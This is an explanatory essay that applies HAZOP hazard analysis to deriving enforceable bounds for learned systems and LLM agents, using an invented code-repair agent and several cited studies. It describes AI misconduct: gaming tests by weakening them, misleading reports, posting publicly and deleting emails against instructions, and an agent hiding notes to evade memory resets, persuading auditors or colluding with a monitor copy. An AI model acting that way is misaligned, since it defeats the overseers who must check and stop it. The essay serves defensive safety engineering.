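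Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) looked more closely inside learned systems in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They analysed an underwater vehicle at three levels: the whole system, the process of building and maintaining its machine-learning component, and the component's inner workings. Each level had its own nodes and guide words, which lets a team ask about deviations that a plant doesn't have, such as training data that differs from what the vehicle encounters at sea.

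The analysis produced hazards, causes, security threats and suggested remedies. Most of these are best described as requirements, since they give developers something to do or protect against but no value that the vehicle must stay within. Two of the researchers, Qi and Zhao, later studied the use of language models as analysts, which is also the subject of the 2026 work described earlier. Some researchers now put more emphasis on monitors that act while a perception system is running, as SMOF's do, because checks made beforehand often aren't enough to certify the system.

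The work that comes closest to a number for a learned component is *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), by Dong, Huang and colleagues. They use HAZOP to find the hazards and fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures, to work out how reliable each component must be. They then estimate how reliable the learned component actually is. They divide its possible inputs into small groups and add up the chance of an error in each, weighted by how often that group occurs:

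```
chance of an error = sum over all groups of
                     (how often the group occurs × chance of an error within it)
```

Suppose an underwater camera system recognises obstacles, with these invented figures.

| Water | How often | Chance of an error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |
| Murky | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00009 |
| Very dark | 1% | 1 in 10 | 0.00100 |

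The total is 0.00118, or about one error in 850 images. If the fault tree allows no more than one in 5,000, the component does not meet the requirement. This method produces a requirement much like the SIL of a trip, with the same limitation. It limits how often the component may be wrong but does not specify what the vehicle should do at any particular moment.

The table does suggest a limit. Almost all the errors come from the 1% of images taken in very dark water. If the vehicle surfaced whenever the light fell below a set level, the error rate in the remaining water would be about one in 5,500, which meets the target. Applying the guide word "less" to light would have identified the variable and the direction. The value would have to come from tests of the camera system at different light levels, and it would hold only while the vehicle worked in water like that in the tests.

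## Could guide words yield bounds for AI agents?

Speed, distance and light level are physical quantities that a sensor can check against a limit. An AI agent works mostly in software. The agents considered here are language models that use tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, to carry out tasks with little supervision. A bound on such an agent is a restriction on its actions that somebody can check, either a number or a yes/no condition.

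Nobody appears to have published a HAZOP study of an agent built on a language model. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among strategies for making systems built on language models safer. The closest worked example is *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), by a scientist at Britain's HSE, though it isn't HSE policy. It covers a self-driving cart in a factory and adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In one row, the cart mistakes a reflective floor for open space. The five published rows recommend better testing, training data and monitoring, but no numerical limit.

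Chambers also applies layer of protection analysis to the cart, using illustrative figures. Drift in the navigation software could cause a collision once in ten years. Four safeguards reduce that to once in a million years, compared with a target of once in 100,000. But Chambers warns that one of them, the cart's own fault detector, may share training data with the navigation software and fail along with it. Two others, a remote override and an emergency stop button, both need a human operator. If the detector isn't counted and the two human safeguards count as one, the result is a collision every 10,000 years, which misses the target by a factor of ten. The same risk of shared failure would arise if a company used one language model both as an agent and to monitor that agent.

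### An agent that repairs one program

In an invented example, an online shop's website sometimes charges the wrong delivery fee. The shop gives an agent access to one repository, which holds the website's code and a record of past changes, and tells it to fix the fault. That instruction is too short to serve as a design intent, so the HAZOP team writes a fuller statement.

| Parameter | Design intent |
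|---|---|
| Activity | Find the fault, correct it, test the correction and report on it |
| Permitted systems | The repository and one isolated test machine |
| Data | The code and made-up orders, but no customer records |
| Recipients | The developer who set the task |
| Spending | Up to $15 of computing |
| Duration | Up to two hours |
| Copies of the agent | One |
| Order | Test, get the developer's approval, then merge |

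Merging a change means adding it to the main version of the code, which the shop publishes every night at 10 pm. Eleven guide words and eight parameters give 88 pairs. The table below lists 15 deviations and uses every guide word at least once.

| Deviation | Possible consequence | Bound | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No** approval | A bad change reaches customers | Merge only with the developer's approval | Yes/no |
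| **More** spending | Large bill | Maximum spending | Number |
| **More** time | Agent keeps acting with nobody watching | Maximum duration | Number |
| **More** copies | Every other error multiplies | One copy | Number |
| **Less** testing | The correction breaks something else | Merge only after every required test has passed | Yes/no |
| Customer records **as well as** made-up orders | Breach of privacy | No access to customer records | Yes/no |
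| The public **as well as** the developer receives the code | Company secrets leak | Send only to listed recipients | Yes/no |
| **Part of** the truth in the report | Developer approves a change without knowing its drawbacks | None that covers every case | No agreed measure |
| **Reverse** of a repair | Agent adds a security weakness | None that covers every case | No agreed measure |
| Systems **other than** the permitted ones | Damage elsewhere in the company | Access only to listed systems | Yes/no |
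| A result **other than** a repair | Tests pass but the fault remains | None that covers every case | No agreed measure |
| **Early** publication | Change goes live at the busiest time of day | Not before 10 pm | Number |
| **Late** removal of access | Somebody misuses the agent's password after the task | Password expires after two hours | Number |
| Merging **before** monitoring finishes | Warning comes too late | Merge only after the monitor's result | Yes/no |
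| Editing **after** approval | Developer approved different code | Approval covers one exact version | Yes/no |

As in the plant examples, "more", "early" and "late" produced numerical limits, and most of the other guide words produced yes/no conditions. The third group has no equivalent in the reactor worksheet. All three of its deviations are qualitative changes, and nobody has a reliable test for them.

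### Setting the numbers

No equipment breaks when the agent spends its sixteenth dollar, so the shop has to start from the loss it can tolerate. Suppose that is $100. The agent can rent computers at $2 a minute, the monitoring software takes 30 minutes to raise an alert, and an employee needs another 10 minutes to stop the agent. The calculation is the same as for the reactor's alarm:

```
alert point = tolerable loss − (rate of spending × time to notice and stop)

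at $2 a minute:   $100 − ($2 × 40) =  $20
at $3 a minute:   $100 − ($3 × 40) = −$20
```

At $2 a minute, the shop can set the alert at $20, just above the cost of a normal repair. At $3 a minute, no alert setting works, so the shop needs an automatic cut-off. Two copies of the agent spending $2 a minute each would cause the same problem, so the spending limit also depends on the limit on copies.

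A payment system can refuse a purchase before it happens, so a cut-off at that point needs no margin. This is an advantage over a chemical plant, where a reactor's trip can't block the next degree of heat beforehand. The shop still needs a margin wherever the check comes after the action.

The 30-minute delay is discussed in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used public documents to reconstruct how an AI company might supervise a coding agent on its own premises, and they question whether a delay that long is adequate when agents act so quickly. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews a session after it ends. A warning could therefore arrive after the change has been merged, which is why the worksheet has a "before" row.

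Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as the point where people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI system makes in time to prevent serious harm. Like a trip point, this definition depends on response time, but it sets no fixed time limit because the time available depends on what the agent can reach.

The two-hour limit has a weaker basis. The shop could base it on experience if nearly all earlier repairs finished within an hour. It would then be an operating limit, because a repair that runs past two hours is unusual but not necessarily dangerous.

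### Conditions that software can check

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied an agent with similar access. The agent does research inside an AI company and can read and change code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius turns hazards into constraints by reversing them. For example, the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders becomes a rule that it must not send them sensitive data. This method quickly produces yes/no conditions, but software can't enforce this rule until somebody defines "sensitive".

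STPA also led Mylius to a hazard that the worksheet above lacks. The developers might detect an attempt to steal data but shut the agent down too late, because managers want to finish a valuable project. The HAZOP team missed this because the design intent describes only what the agent does, not the people who can stop it. If the team added "shutdown on request" to the intent, the guide word "late" would lead them to the same hazard and to a maximum shutdown time.

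*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed route from a hazard to an enforceable rule. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, telling them that the treatment is the reason.

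Doshi and colleagues use a version of STPA that starts from what each person values. The user values privacy, so one requirement is that emails leave out private information unless the user allows it. The other people at a meeting value prompt notice, so the agent must tell them about any change. The researchers then restate both requirements in terms of the tools. An email must not contain anything that should be kept private from its recipient, and after every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee.

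They sort the resulting rules into four types:

- some actions are always blocked, such as putting private data in an email;
- some are compulsory, such as the email after a change;
- some need no confirmation, such as the first notice to each person;
- some need the user's consent, such as including a private reason.

Separate software would check each use of a tool before it happens, so the rules wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The researchers built a formal model of this setup and had a program search it for violations, much as the model checker did for the robots. The program soon found a way for private data to leak without the rules, but found none once they were added. The agent could still move events and notify people under the rules.

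That result applies to the model, which covers sequences of actions only up to a certain length. The software to enforce the rules on a real agent had been planned but not built. It would need every piece of data to be labeled as private or not. The Model Context Protocol, today's standard for connecting agents to tools, doesn't require such labels, and a wrong label would let the email through.

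### Deviations without an agreed measure

The shop's developer can count dollars and check a list of recipients, but has no comparable test for whether a report is honest. An agent might mention every change it made and still describe a risky one so blandly that the developer overlooks it.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) why such properties are hard to specify. "Harm", for instance, is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Whether advice turns out to be harmful may also depend on many facts about the world. A rule that the agent must never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid that difficulty, but it would require a reliable way to find out what the agent believes.

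A company can use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies the property it cares about. For the repair agent, the obvious proxy for "the fault is gone" is that all the tests pass. Proxies often become unreliable once a system tries to maximise them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The agent could make every test pass by weakening the tests. The team can prevent that by forbidding changes to the tests, but the agent might still write code that gives the right fee only for the orders in the tests.

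The three deviations in this group should still have rows in the worksheet. A blank in the "bound" column shows that the shop is relying on the developer's judgement and should give the developer enough time to read the code. But Carlucci and colleagues warn that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside the code tends to confirm what the agent says it intended, even without time pressure. The shop could ask the developer to read the code first, which is a yes/no condition on the developer.

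Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of bounds. Their "guaranteed safe" AI would have three parts:

- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a world model, which predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

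A HAZOP study could contribute to the first part. The researchers rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every situation. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express, so the worksheet's list of systems and recipients would be at that level if somebody wrote it in a formal language. The researchers think some rules of this kind are already feasible. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that stops working after a set time.

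The study would do less for the other two parts. To prove that customer records can't leave the shop, the verifier needs a world model that includes every way they could leave. If the model omits the printer, the proof doesn't cover printed copies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority but says that reliable world models are still hard to build. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A HAZOP worksheet also makes assumptions explicit, on a smaller scale.

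### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long tasks that had failed in ways the tests before deployment hadn't captured. A limited number of people were using it inside the company. In one incident, the model violated its instructions by posting to public GitHub, a site where developers share code. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after writing new tests, adding monitoring that follows a whole task, and giving users more control.

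In HAZOP terms, this was "as well as" or "other than" applied to recipients, depending on whether the intended recipients also got the material. The repair agent's worksheet has a row for this deviation, with a yes/no bound. But OpenAI's model had an instruction not to post there, so somebody had already thought of the deviation. As at Texas City, having a rule didn't prevent the event. A HAZOP study would have helped only if it had led the company to enforce the rule outside the model, for example by blocking the connection.

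The second incident involved an agent called OpenClaw, which ran out of control in a Meta AI security researcher's email inbox, according to her account reported by TechCrunch in February 2026. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it among real failures that include deleting emails without permission. The deviation is "no approval", or deletion "before" approval. The natural bound is a yes/no condition, but a numerical limit would also help. If the mail program allowed only five deletions a minute and the owner took ten minutes to notice, she would lose at most 50 emails.

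These matches are weak evidence for the method. Anyone who writes a worksheet after reading about an incident will find a row for it, and "other than" is broad enough to fit almost anything. A better test would be for a team to write and date its worksheet before an agent goes into service, and for someone else to compare it later with what went wrong. Known incidents will also make agents look easier to bound than they are, because people notice a public post or an empty inbox but may never discover a misleading report.

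### Why telling the agent isn't enough

Shen and colleagues measured how often an agent breaks a rule it was given earlier in a conversation. They call this failure GHOST, short for Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything, and the agent complies. After a long, harmless conversation about other things, the user asks it to carry on tidying, and the agent starts deleting without asking.

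The researchers wrote 103 such scenarios, covering email, files, finance and other areas. They ran each in four versions, with a short or long conversation in between, and with or without the user repeating the rule when resuming the task. Nobody tried to trick the agent. The table shows how often GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed the task but broke the rule.

| | Rule repeated | Rule stated only earlier |
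|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The model could follow the rule and could recall it after a short conversation. It had trouble only when the conversation was long and nobody repeated the rule. In 11.5% of the matched pairs of runs, it was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it. The figure ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across the seven models tested. The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, far less text than an agent would produce in hours of work.

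The researchers then added two safeguards. One uses a language model to store each rule and remind the agent of it when a related task resumes. The other is a fixed program that checks every proposed action and blocks or corrects any that would break a stored rule. With both in place, GPT-5.5 broke no rules, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, had the highest failure rate, at 27.8%. Reminders alone cut that rate to 3.7%, and checks alone cut it to 1.7%.

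The absence of violations in 515 runs doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the true rate were one in 200, 515 independent runs would still show no violations about 8% of the time, and these runs were not fully independent because they repeated the same 103 scenarios five times. The checks also depend on the language model having stored the right rule. Even so, the experiment supports the view that something other than the agent should enforce a bound.

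Shen and colleagues also show how a small risk accumulates. If each risky action has the same chance p of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is:

```
chance of a violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With a chance of one in 1,000 per action, the total reaches 5% after about 51 actions and 63% after 1,000. This gives the shop a better reason to limit how long the agent runs. If it accepted a 5% chance of a violation per task, it would stop the agent after 51 risky actions. Counting actions makes more sense than counting minutes, because a fast agent can do more in two hours than a slow one. OpenAI makes a similar point without numbers when it says that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. But the shop can't use the formula until somebody has measured p for this agent on this kind of work.

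### When the intent is vague

Carlucci and colleagues considered HAZOP for their coding agent but decided against it. They say it assumes clearly defined nodes with a clear design intent, and doesn't allow for an adversary. *ARGOS* (2026), which is about robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, makes the related criticism that hazard analyses based on a fixed list of functions can't cover the behaviour that each new instruction creates. Even *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which supports the method, warns that the results may be questionable if the study's boundary is too large or poorly defined.

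One reply is to give agents narrower jobs. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a single task, because they think precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent and a narrow one is easier to secure. The repair agent's intent fitted in a table of eight rows. A team could also write the intent as a list of permissions, so that anything not on the list is a deviation, whatever the user asks for.

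This makes the agent less useful, because it has to stop and ask whenever the repair needs a system that isn't on the list. When that happens often, people start to approve requests without reading them. The objection therefore seems right about a general assistant that can use all of somebody's accounts, but weak for an agent with one repository and one job.

### When no physical law fixes the number

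The temperature at which the steel at Longford turned brittle was a physical property of the steel, whereas the shop chose the repair agent's $100 limit based on what it could afford to lose. Mylius suggests that hazard analysis can show where an AI company needs a threshold for a model's capabilities, but the analysis doesn't supply the threshold's value.

Plants make similar choices, though. They decide whether a vessel bursting once in 100,000 years is tolerable and whether a shift needs two trained people, because chemistry doesn't settle either question. A company can defend a number if it states the loss it will accept and has measured how quickly it can respond. The shop has stated its acceptable loss with the $20 alert, and it could measure its response time with a few timed drills.

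A bigger difference is that agents, unlike steel, change over time. When a company replaces the underlying model, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues call this a model swap discontinuity. They also describe slower changes, in which exceptions to the permissions pile up, staff remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and the volume of code grows but the number of reviewers stays the same.

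Plants already review their limits when they install new equipment, and companies could do the same when they adopt a new model. Tetteh and colleagues set eight constraints for their own hazard-analysis tool, including a similar rule that fixes the version of the model in use. They also link each constraint to the code that enforces it, so that a program can find any constraint that has no such code. Some bounds, such as a limit of one copy, need little revision because they mean the same for any model, but a limit of 51 risky actions would need updating as new measurements come in.

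### When the agent works around the bound

Unlike a chemical, a deceptive agent might search for gaps in a safety system. An agent might also find one while trying to finish a task, without any wish to cause harm. In one scenario Mylius describes, the company clears the agent's memory between tasks so that it can't build up a plan over time. The agent gets around this by hiding notes in files it is allowed to edit. In another, the agent persuades the human auditor to accept suspicious work.

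Guide words can help the team find such gaps if it treats each safeguard as its own node. The guide word "part of", applied to the memory reset, gives a reset that clears the memory but leaves the files, which is the first of those scenarios. The remedy is to delete or inspect the files as well. The team would still have to think of files as a kind of memory, and a capable agent might think of something that nobody on the team had.

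Enforcing the bound outside the agent is a stronger reply. The agent can't use persuasion to open a blocked network connection, and it can't use a password it doesn't have. But it might persuade a person to open the connection, so the people who can grant exceptions need limits too. A second AI system acting as a monitor is less dependable. One of the possible monitors Mylius lists is another copy of the same untrusted model, which might collude with the agent.

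This objection is harder to answer than the first two, and it also applies to methods other than HAZOP. One of the methods that Carlucci and colleagues chose over HAZOP looks for accidents that arise from ordinary variation in people's work. They acknowledge that it assumes everybody is doing their best, so an agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring would break that assumption. A company with such an agent would need people to attack the safeguards deliberately, and it should give the agent little access until they have tried.

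### When there are too many combinations

The repair agent's 88 pairs of guide word and parameter form 3,828 combinations of two and about 110,000 of three. Agents make such combinations more likely because they choose the order of their actions. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which an agent read private code it had access to and then published it. The agent might need each action for its work, but the leak came from doing one after the other.

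Extra agents add combinations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe together. Agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, or reinforce each other's mistakes instead of correcting them. If the shop had three copies of its agent check each other's repairs, it couldn't count them as three independent safeguards.

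A language model could easily write out all the combinations, but somebody would have to check them. In the plant study by Lee and colleagues, most of the scenarios the models produced were invalid. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest scenarios for their own analysis, and they treat the results as candidates, not a complete list.

A better reply is to bound the outcome rather than the steps that lead to it. The reactor's temperature limit works whether the cause is a failed pump, a fire or both. Similarly, a rule that customer records must never reach an outside address covers every sequence of actions that could send them there, even those nobody has listed. The software has to recognise a customer record after the agent has summarised or translated it, and under Doshi and colleagues' proposed scheme, the summary would inherit the original's privacy label. No such label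 exists for a mistake that one agent passes to another, so the shop could use this kind of bound for the leak but would still need a person to find the mistake.
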